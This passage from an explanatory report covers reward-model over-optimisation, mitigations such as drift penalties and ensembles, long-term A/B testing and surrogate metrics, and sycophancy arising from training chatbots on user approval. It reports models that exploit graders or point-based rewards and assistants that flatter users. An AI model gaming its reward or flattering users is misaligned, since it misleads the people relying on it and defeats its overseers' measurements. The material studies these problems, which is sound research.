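KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, whether or not the change is an improvement. Changes unrelated to the reward increase it, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and barely increase it. Reinforcement learning also produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

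The experiments measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any further gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall has also appeared with newer models and other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

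In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade its answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. The cheap grader and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger grader is also a proxy, but a constant bias in it couldn't make its score fall while the other rose.

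*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent that earned points for behaviour such as searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. It learned to do all of these, but its rate of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the permitted answer length did not help, because the fault was in how the reward added up the points.

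The main change concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

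where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the team allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. A team should therefore allow more drift only as the logarithm of its data grows, and collecting data soon brings small returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about a quarter. The formula fitted well for three sizes of proxy and with noisy labels, but the study used no human judgements, and it simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers.

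There is still little evidence on how model size affects over-optimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses Gao and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes alongside two other studies. In one, more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more. In the other, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

### When limiting drift does not help

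Because quality falls as the model drifts from the original, one precaution is to penalise drift by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the reward during training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error's size grows.

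Suppose the reward overrates one in a billion of the original model's answers by more than 1,000 points. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15. If the errors continue this heavy-tailed pattern, so that one in 10¹⁵ answers is overrated by more than 100,000 points, the new model can gain the same 10 points by giving those answers one time in 10,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. Using even rarer and larger errors, a model can gain any amount of average reward with almost no KL divergence. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so they are no more useful. This does not work with light-tailed errors, because extreme errors are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence.

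Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. The proof that light-tailed errors allow unlimited improvement also requires the errors to be independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues think a lack of independence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues saw. In the bait example, the error, E − W, is B + 0.5B², which is light-tailed, but the bait that inflates the score also reduces the worth.

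Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that dependence between the target and the error makes no essential difference when both are light-tailed. This can't hold for every kind of dependence, because the bait example is a counterexample.

In practice, drift penalties have a mixed record:

- In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings.
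- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and models exploited the grader to a similar extent at all of them.
- In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it held the model close to a worse starting point.
- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell from 42 correct answers out of 84 to 28 while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The sample is small, but a low divergence clearly doesn't prove that a model is still sound.

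*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the drift penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without repairing the proxy. The paper adds that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have succeeded without one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that penalising solutions in which small parameter changes sharply alter the result worked better than a drift penalty, especially with weak reward models.

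### Other ways to limit the pressure

| Method | Mechanism it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Extremal, unless errors are heavy-tailed | Holds back good changes along with bad ones |
| Early stopping | Extremal | A second, better measure of the target |
| Several reward models | Regressional, and extremal where the models disagree | Training and running them all |
| Constraints | Any harm that the team can measure | Lost gains, and more to measure |
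| Random choice among good options | Extremal | Missing the best options |
| Retraining the proxy | Extremal | A steady supply of new judgements |

None of these does much about adversarial failure, because people can adapt to the new rule as well.

Early stopping works only if the team can tell that quality has peaked without relying on the proxy. Yang and colleagues ran their stronger grader every 20 training steps. It cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so they could afford it for checks but not for training. The peak is visible only after training has passed it, so a team also has to save earlier versions of the model. Stopping early does little about causal failure, which is present from the first step.

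An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest. Averaging reduces independent errors. If a single proxy's noise has the same variance as the target, half of a high score is due to noise. Averaging four such proxies with independent errors reduces that share to a fifth. An ensemble can't remove errors that all its models share. For example, if the people who supplied the training data like apologies, every model will reward apologies. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

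Rubric dropout applies the same idea with fewer resources. At each training step, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, the average score from the stronger grader late in training was 57.4% when half the criteria were removed, compared with 50.4% without dropout. Even with dropout, the score fell 16 points from its peak.

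A team can also subtract points from answers that are unlike those the reward model was trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the results of ordinary best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems improved and then worsened as the number of answers grew, while results with this penalty kept improving. A penalty that is too large also rejects answers that are unusual because they are better.

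Designers can follow the advice to hold omitted features constant by adding constraints. The constraint is usually a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set margin, however the main metric changes. For example, a team might maximise a feed's engagement as long as survey ratings don't fall by more than 1%. A guardrail also catches causal failures if it measures the target in a different way, but it can't protect a feature that nobody measures.

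Another option is to choose at random among the candidates that score well on the proxy instead of always taking the top one. In the bait example with 1,000 posts, a random choice from the 100 most engaging has an expected worth of about +0.2, compared with −0.6 for the top post. Random choice does much worse than taking the top post when the proxy is sound. If bait were harmless, the top post would be worth 2.3 on average and the random choice only 1.2. The method also fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that, in this case, the candidates above the cutoff become no better than average as the cutoff rises.

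Finally, a team can retrain the proxy on fresh judgements of the system's current output, so that its training data covers cases that were previously extreme. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining does not change the regressional part of the loss.

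## Judging long-term effects from short experiments

Even with a good proxy, a team can rarely wait six months for a result, so it extrapolates from the first week or two. The risk depends on how often a change that helps at first later does harm, or the reverse.

### How often effects change sign

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful published check of such predictions. It used 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones. The researchers predicted the average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of each test. They then judged whether each new version was better, worse or not detectably different, once from the prediction and once from all 63 days of data. The two judgements agreed about 95% of the time.

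That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no detectable difference" at 63 days would have been right about 79% of the time. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% were detectable improvements at 63 days, and none were detectably harmful. Those launches would have included 65% of all the detectable improvements.

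Decisions based on two weeks of data missed about a third of the good changes but approved no clearly bad ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile, because Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find as many improvements as two-month tests do, and the shorter cycle allows up to four times as many. But the two-week and 63-day results agree partly because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Two months is also too short to detect the slowest effects.

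In Microsoft's own experiments, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) looked for statistically significant results, meaning ones too large to be plausibly due to chance, that later became significant in the opposite direction because of novelty or primacy. They report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that they "could not find a single experiment" where this happened. Significant effects more often grew in their original direction. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe novelty as an interest in new technology that tends to wear off, and primacy as engagement that grows over time.

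They also explain why teams often think they see a reversal when there is none. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after 21 days. As more data come in, the running total drifts back towards zero, which looks like a trend. One of their graphs, from an A/A test in which both groups get the same version, starts with a loss and seems about to cross into a gain.

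Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper agreed that the published literature probably overstates reversals, because a reversal is more interesting to write about than a result that held up. But reversals can also be missed, because companies usually stop a test that looks bad after a few weeks and so seldom find out whether a change that lost at first would have gained later. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this practice, arguing that extending a clearly negative test beyond a couple of weeks has little value. The advice suits most changes, but Facebook and YouTube would have missed gains that they found by waiting.

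The workshop's verdict that reversals are "rare" is an informed judgement. The organisers drafted propositions from public evidence and their own experience, and the attendees then spent eight hours discussing and revising them. This process can bring out what companies know from unpublished tests, but it can't produce a rate, because nobody counted the reversals in a known set of long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The main count behind the verdict stops at two months, and most of the attendees' experience comes from tests too short to show a late reversal.

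### Four changes whose effects reversed

In one Facebook experiment, some users received only the few notifications that a model predicted they would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. At first they visited less. The data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. According to their account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the drop in visits slowly shrank and then became a gain.

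According to Meta (2022), Instagram later also substantially reduced the number of notifications it sent, with no decline in engagement. It had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click, and switched to choosing them by how much extra activity each one would cause. A click is weak evidence that a notification had any effect, because the person may have been about to open the app anyway.

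Facebook also kept a group of users whose feed ranking used fewer quality terms. The biggest effect came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Facebook presumably kept changing its ranking during that time, so the one-month and two-year comparisons may not involve exactly the same terms.

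YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues took this result and Facebook's two-year result from books, and neither comes with a figure for the final effect, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

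The Bing experiment is much better documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 on 2.2 million users, half of whom got worse search results from an older, less sophisticated ranking algorithm. Almost every query returned a different top ten, though the first few results often stayed the same.

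Users with the worse results made over 2% more distinct queries per session on the first day (3.66 compared with 3.57), because they had to search harder. They also started slightly more sessions for the first three days. The number of sessions then declined, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, these users were active on 0.335% fewer days, although they did not give up on Bing any sooner.

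The early rise in sessions was never statistically significant, so the experiment does not contradict what Kohavi and colleagues found. It does show that return visits respond slowly. A team that stopped after a week would have seen more queries and no detectable loss of sessions, and might have concluded that the worse algorithm was better. The rate of successful searches, in which the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, fell immediately. Using that rate as the short-term metric would have revealed the problem without a longer test.

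### When the size changes but the sign does not

More often, an effect keeps its direction but ends up much larger or smaller. Pandora, a music-streaming service funded mostly by advertising, ran one of the longest experiments of this kind. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard different combinations of advertising breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average ads per break (1, 1.5 or 2). Everyone stayed in the same group throughout.

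Pandora listeners who got more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all in the final month of the experiment. The effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. These listeners were also more likely to pay for the ad-free version, so Pandora recovered some of the lost advertising income.

A short experiment can lead to the wrong launch decision even if the effect it measures grows over time without changing direction. Suppose a heavier ad schedule earns 10% more per hour of listening but reduces listening by 4% in the first month and by 12% in the long run. Revenue is then up 5.6% in the first month (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056) but down 3.2% in the long run (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968). These figures are invented, apart from the threefold ratio between the long-run and first-month drops in listening.

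*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with over 7 million users, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. A six-month test of a heavier ad schedule would therefore show the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

Google also found that people using its search page gradually become less willing to click on any ads after seeing poor ones, and more willing after seeing good ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe studies that typically lasted about three months. In ten of these studies, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, all at about the same rate. Hohnhold and O'Brien reported in *Focus on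 the Long-Term* (2015) that the main cause was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked.

Largely because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and it reports that both users and the business benefited. Hohnhold and colleagues call the view that more ads bring in more money misguided in the long run, but short tests might have supported it. As in the example above, a response that grew without changing direction may have been enough to reverse the effect on revenue.

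Pinterest tested its badges for more than a year, and their effect shrank over that time. Launching them was still the right decision, but anyone who had planned around the early gain of 7% would have expected almost three times the real benefit. In a YouTube experiment with more varied recommendations, an early reading would have understated the benefit. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect on the number of daily viewers was still growing after four months.

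### Projecting the same metric forward

The simplest way to forecast the long-term effect on a metric is to use the short-term effect on the same metric. To predict the effect on daily active users in six months, the team measures the effect on daily active users now and, if necessary, multiplies it by a conversion factor. A surrogate is any short-term measurement used to estimate a long-term effect. Specialists call this one an autosurrogate because the metric is a surrogate for its own later value.

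Participants at the workshop found autosurrogates hard to beat, at least for deciding what to launch. Autosurrogates work poorly for metrics that have no short-term version, such as the share of users active in a given month, and for metrics that count rare events, such as travel bookings. Early revenue can also mislead when a company earns it by annoying its users, and early behaviour of any kind may be a poor guide to the long-term effects of a radically new product.

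The conversion factor matters most for metrics like DAU, which respond slowly. The participants estimated that after a change in ranking on a social network, the effect on DAU takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size L exponentially with a half-life of *h* days, then on day *t* it is

E(t) = L(1 − 2^(−t/h))

and its average over the first T days is

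A(T) = L[1 − (h / (T ln 2))(1 − 2^(−T/h))]

With a half-life of 30 days, this gives the following shares of the final effect.

| Length of test | Effect on the last day | Average over the test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | 8% |
| 14 days | 28% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 28% |
| 63 days | 77% | 47% |
| 90 days | 88% | 58% |
| 180 days | 98% | 76% |

To estimate the final effect, the team has to multiply the day-7 effect by about 6.7, or the first week's average by about 13. Mixing up the two factors would make the forecast wrong by a factor of about two. Even the 63-day average is less than half the final effect, so it may be a mistake to treat two months as the long run.

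The forecast is also sensitive to the half-life, which a team seldom knows well. If DAU is up 0.02% on day 7, the forecast final gain is 0.07% with a half-life of 15 days, 0.13% with 30 days, and 0.26% with 60 days. Multiplying also scales up the noise. If the day 7 measurement is 0.02% plus or minus 0.03%, the forecast with a 30-day half-life is 0.13% plus or minus 0.20%, so the team is no surer than before that there is any gain.

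A single curve of this shape can never change sign, so it can't be used to forecast a reversal. A reversal requires two opposing effects that act at different speeds. Suppose that removing a clickbait filter raises activity by 0.5% at once, while lost trust gradually lowers it by up to 1%, with a half-life of 180 days. The net effect is +0.47% after a week and +0.39% after a month. It reaches zero after 180 days and is −0.44% after two years. The numbers are invented, but the result resembles what happened at Facebook, and the first month's data would not have revealed the decline.

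### The surrogate index

When the long-run metric itself moves too slowly or too rarely, a team can predict it from several quicker measures. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang introduced the usual method, the surrogate index, in 2019. It has three steps:

1. Take users whose long-run outcome is already known, and fit a model that predicts this outcome from their behaviour in the first week or two.
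2. Apply the model to everyone in the new A/B test, so that each user has a predicted long-run outcome.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from that of the group with the change.

In general, the index is the expected long-run outcome Y for someone with short-run measures S and background characteristics X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

In the simplest version, the prediction for user *i* is a weighted sum of the short-run measures,

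μᵢ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖSᵢₖ

and the estimated long-run effect is Σₖ βₖΔₖ, where Δₖ is the short-run effect on measure *k*. At Netflix, the measures were simply the daily values of the outcome itself for the first 14 days.

Suppose a model fitted to last year's users predicts 3 extra active days per month later in the year for each extra active day in the first week, and 0.5 for each extra save. If a new ranking raises active days in the first week by 0.02 and saves by 0.1, the predicted long-run effect is 3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.11 extra active days per month.

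The estimate is correct only under strong assumptions. The first, usually called surrogacy, is that the change affects the long-run outcome only through the measures in the index. *PROXIMA* (2026) traces the idea to criteria that the biostatistician Ross Prentice published in 1989 for judging whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate could substitute for its effect on the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a ranking violates this assumption almost by definition, because it keeps affecting users after measurement stops.

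Another assumption is that no hidden factor affects both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome. People with plenty of free time save more items and come back more often, so the weight on saves partly reflects free time. If an extra save really caused only 0.1 extra active days, the effect in the example would be 0.07, not 0.11. Random assignment in the new test doesn't remove this bias, because the weights come from ordinary usage data. Such bias can be serious. In Goli and colleagues' study of Pandora, several standard methods applied to ordinary data suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

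The relationship found in the old data also has to hold in the new test. Users, seasons and products change, and a short test over-represents the most active people, because someone who opens the app once a month may not appear in it.

Most of the workshop's participants expected these assumptions to fail on their platforms, but two organisations that used such an index found its results highly correlated with long-term effects. An index can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right launch decisions. Its margin of error calls for more caution. The margin looks narrow because predictions vary less from user to user than real outcomes do, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

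Participants also preferred simple indices to elaborate ones, because decision-makers usually want to know why the number changed. In the example, they could see at once that almost half of the predicted gain came from saves, and ask whether the new design had merely made the save button easier to press by accident.

### The surrogate paradox

A change can raise a surrogate that improves the long-run outcome and still make that outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. One cause is a side effect that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose each extra click a week leads to 0.2 more visits later. A new headline style adds 2 clicks a week, but it also erodes trust, which reduces later visits by 0.7. An index based on clicks would predict a gain of 0.4 visits, but visits actually fall by 0.3.

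The paradox can arise even when everything works through clicks. In this invented case, half of the users are newcomers and half are regulars.

| Users | Effect on weekly clicks | Later visits per extra click | Effect on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Regulars | +4 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Average | +1.5 | 0.55 | −0.3 |

More clicks lead to more visits in both groups, yet average clicks rise while average visits fall, because the extra clicks came from people whose visits depend little on clicks. An index based on the average relationship would predict a gain of about 0.8 visits (1.5 × 0.55). An index that distinguishes newcomers from regulars would correctly predict the fall, so it helps to include background characteristics. *PROXIMA* proposes a routine audit to score a proxy's reliability and identify groups of users for whom it fails.

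According to Kohavi and colleagues, a bug in Bing gave some users very poor search results, and queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives tracked its share of all searches and its revenue from them as long-term goals. But people were searching again because their first search had failed, and clicking on ads because the ads had become more useful than the results.

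Kohavi and colleagues dealt with the problem by splitting the metric into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test can't measure a change's effect on the number of users, because the company decides how many to put in each group. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, though a drop can also mean that people have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main criterion for experiments. When Song and colleagues tested degraded search results, queries per session rose from the first day and sessions fell later.

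### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can learn from them instead of from ordinary usage data. For each experiment, it compares the early effects on quick measures with the eventual effect on the long-run metric. It then gives most weight to the measures whose early effects best predicted the eventual one. Because the experiments are randomised, free time and other personal differences can't create a link between the quick measures and the long-run metric the way they do in usage data.

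Netflix built a proxy metric from past experiments in this way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments (2025)* describes how the company checked it on 123 earlier tests similar to those it would be used for. For each of several possible launch rules, the researchers estimated how much the company's main long-run metric would have gained in total if Netflix had always followed that rule. The new metric did better than the old one, so Netflix adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests. This is a practical way to judge a proxy because it measures the quality of the decisions without assuming a particular theory of how users behave.

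Estimating the weights with an ordinary regression of long-run effects on short-run ones gives biased results. In any test, one group's users may by chance be slightly keener, so they click more in the first week and also return more in the sixth month. Early clicks will therefore seem to predict later visits even across tests of changes that do nothing. A team can check for this bias by randomly reshuffling users between the groups in its old tests. Any relationship that remains is due to chance differences between users.

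One remedy is to randomly split the users in each test into two halves, then estimate the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent. Larger experiments also help, because chance differences shrink as groups grow.

Few companies have enough long tests for this. They need at least as many tests as the index has measures, and the tests have to be of a similar kind. A relationship learned from notification experiments may mislead a team testing a new ranking. The available tests are also a biased sample, because teams tend to end ordinary tests early if the effect is very large in either direction.

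No amount of past data protects a surrogate against causal failure, where a change improves the surrogate but not the long-term outcome it is meant to predict. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days.

### Long holdouts and post-periods

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking whether a surrogate works. At least seven of the platforms they cover run some tests of single features for three months or more. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses a Facebook holdout group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

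Long tests have drawbacks besides the wait. Engineers have to keep the old version working, and some users go without an improvement. The new version also tends to change over time, so a year-long test compares the old version with a series of new ones. Withholding a dozen changes from a holdout group shows whether they helped overall, but not which of them did.

A longer test does not necessarily give a more precise result. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user hardly narrows as a Bing test goes on, because differences between users grow along with the average. To detect a small effect on such a metric, a team needs more users in the test from the start. Running the test for longer gives slow effects time to appear.

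Hohnhold and colleagues at Google wanted to measure how months of seeing more ads changed people's habits, but the immediate effect of the extra ads was much larger and varied with the season and with other updates. They solved this by adding a post-period, when the treatment has ended and both groups get the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned during the treatment. A similar comparison before the test confirms that the groups started out alike.

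A post-period gives no results until the test is over. To follow the change as it happens, Google adds a second group that gets the new version for one day only, with different users chosen at random each day. On any given day, this group sees the same ads as the people who have had the new version for months. If 10% of the one-day users click on an ad and 9.5% of the long-term users do, the extra exposure has reduced willingness to click by 5%. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

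Both designs isolate the learned part of an effect, so the team has to add the immediate part back to get the full long-run effect of a permanent change. Both also track users through browser cookies, which some people delete, so the long-term group is increasingly made up of people who keep theirs. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because ad quality predicted the changes and should be unrelated to cookie deletion.

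Post-periods can also show that a change had little or no lasting effect. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection (2020)* reports that personalising Spotify's podcast recommendations changed streaming patterns a good deal during an experiment, but the differences quickly shrank after it ended, and some disappeared. The recommendations had affected what people played without changing what they looked for on their own. This evidence is limited because Spotify briefly removed its main podcast shelf after the test, which gave people fewer chances to show a changed habit.

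The effects of a bad experience can last longer. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing bug so serious that, three months later, affected users had not fully returned to their earlier level of use. If the company keeps these users grouped together for its next test, the old damage will look like an effect of the new change. Assigning users to groups afresh for each test avoids this.

### Which changes need a long test

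Two weeks of data on the long-run metric itself is a reasonable basis for launching most changes. Sigerson and colleagues identify three kinds of change whose early results reverse more often, and these need a long test.

| Kind of change | Why early results mislead | Time scale in known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality and relevance, including which notifications to send | Poor material gets clicks at once, while trust and habits change slowly | Three months at YouTube, a year for Facebook's notifications, up to two years for its quality terms |
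| Heavy monetisation, such as more ads or aggressive selling in games | Money comes in at once, while users leave gradually | More than a year at Pandora |
| Pricing | The first customers to respond are not typical | About four months for a typical pricing test at Airbnb |

The pricing problem at Airbnb comes from the time between booking and stay. A pricing strategy aimed at late, high-paying guests looks bad in its first weeks, because it has lost early bookings and the late ones have not yet come in. Sigerson and colleagues report that this "lead-day bias" can reverse the sign of the result.

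A team should decide which category a change belongs to before the test starts. Otherwise it will be tempted to extend the tests whose results it dislikes and stop the others. The early result should then affect only how many people get the change in the meantime. If heavier advertising raises revenue in the first month, a cautious team will keep it to a small group until any effect on use has had time to appear. If a clickbait filter reduces watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, the team can keep it running for a small group, which limits the loss, and find out whether watch time recovers.

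It also makes sense to run long tests on a random sample of ordinary changes. Companies reserve long tests mostly for their biggest changes, so they have little evidence about whether two weeks is long enough to judge the rest.

### What carries over to chatbots

None of the long-run experiments described above involved a chatbot, so the warning from Sigerson and colleagues about reusing a surrogate from one kind of experiment in another applies to chatbots. For example, we can't use a one-month half-life for changes to a feed to estimate how fast people respond to a different language model.

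Some of this reasoning also applies to assistants. People may enjoy a more flattering assistant right away, as they might a feed with more clickbait, and discover the harm much later, if at all. Changes to an assistant's tone or willingness to disagree therefore belong in the same category as changes to content quality. But a longer test that tracks only return visits may not be enough, because return visits reportedly rose with GPT-4o's flattery and could have stayed high indefinitely. The test would also need to measure whether the answers helped.

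Long-term effects are also hard to measure in assistants for practical reasons. Companies replace their models often, so a year-long holdout would mean running an outdated model for a small group of users. Many customers pay by the month, and the workshop's participants found retention hard to measure in ordinary tests when people decide whether to renew only about every 30 days.

A company could run a cheaper experiment, modelled on Google's one-day groups, by giving its new model to randomly chosen users for a single day and comparing them with people who have had it for three months. Since both groups would be using the same model, a difference in how often they check its answers or notice its mistakes would reflect what the second group had learned from using it longer.

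## Training assistants on user approval

User ratings are an attractive reward signal for training a chatbot because they are plentiful, come from people asking about things that matter to them, and save the company from paying others to judge answers. But users usually rate an answer before they can know whether it was right or whether the advice worked, so training on these ratings favours answers that please users at that moment.

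### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the process for an assistant whose users can add a "love" reaction to a reply:

1. The company takes replies from live conversations and labels each one 1 if the user loved it and 0 if not.
2. It trains a reward model on these labels to predict the probability that a reply will get a love reaction.
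3. It combines this prediction with the scores of two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety.
4. It trains the assistant on the combined score with reinforcement learning.

The first step treats a missing reaction like disapproval, so the reward model learns the tastes of the people who react. Suppose that only 2% of users ever react, and that they give a love reaction to 30% of warm replies and 20% of plain ones. The other 98% prefer plain replies but never react. Warm replies then get a love reaction 0.6% of the time and plain replies 0.4%, so the reward model favours warm replies even though most users prefer plain ones.

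A company can get feedback from more users by asking for ratings, but the ratings may not vary much. The chatbot app Chai asks for a rating of one to four stars on 5% of its replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84% of these ratings were four stars and fewer than 2% were one star. The ratings were more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones. When Chai used a reward model to choose between candidate replies, a model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on the length of conversations (+1.2%, plus or minus 2.5), while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars made them 9.8% longer.

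How much weight a company gives to approval in the third step matters as much as the ratings themselves. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted approval is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2*w*. Training favours the candid answer when *w* is below 0.4 and the flattering one when *w* is above 0.4. A small change in the weight can reverse the direction of training, even if neither signal has changed.

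### Why agreement is an easy way to raise the score

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. It wins approval easily because it works on almost any topic and requires no knowledge of it. Users can also see immediately that an answer agrees with them, while checking whether it is correct takes effort. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human judgements in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

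Training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong habit. Reward models trained on comparisons usually assume that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Suppose that people shown two equally good answers choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

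If the company then trains the assistant with a drift penalty of strength β, and training reaches its optimum, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of e^(0.41/β). An assistant that originally gave the agreeable answer 10% of the time will give it 20% of the time if β is 0.5 and 87% if β is 0.1, even though people's preference is 60 to 40 in both cases.

Training on human judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't always increase sycophancy. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows at first, roughly speaking, if the original model's answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than its other answers. If raters reliably mark down false agreement, training will reduce it.

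### What flattering answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer flattery even when it affects their judgement. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot sided with a randomly chosen half of them and took the opposite view with the rest.

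People whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. A company that trained on these ratings, or compared versions by how often users returned, would tend to favour a chatbot that sides with users, even though it leaves them less willing to repair their relationships.

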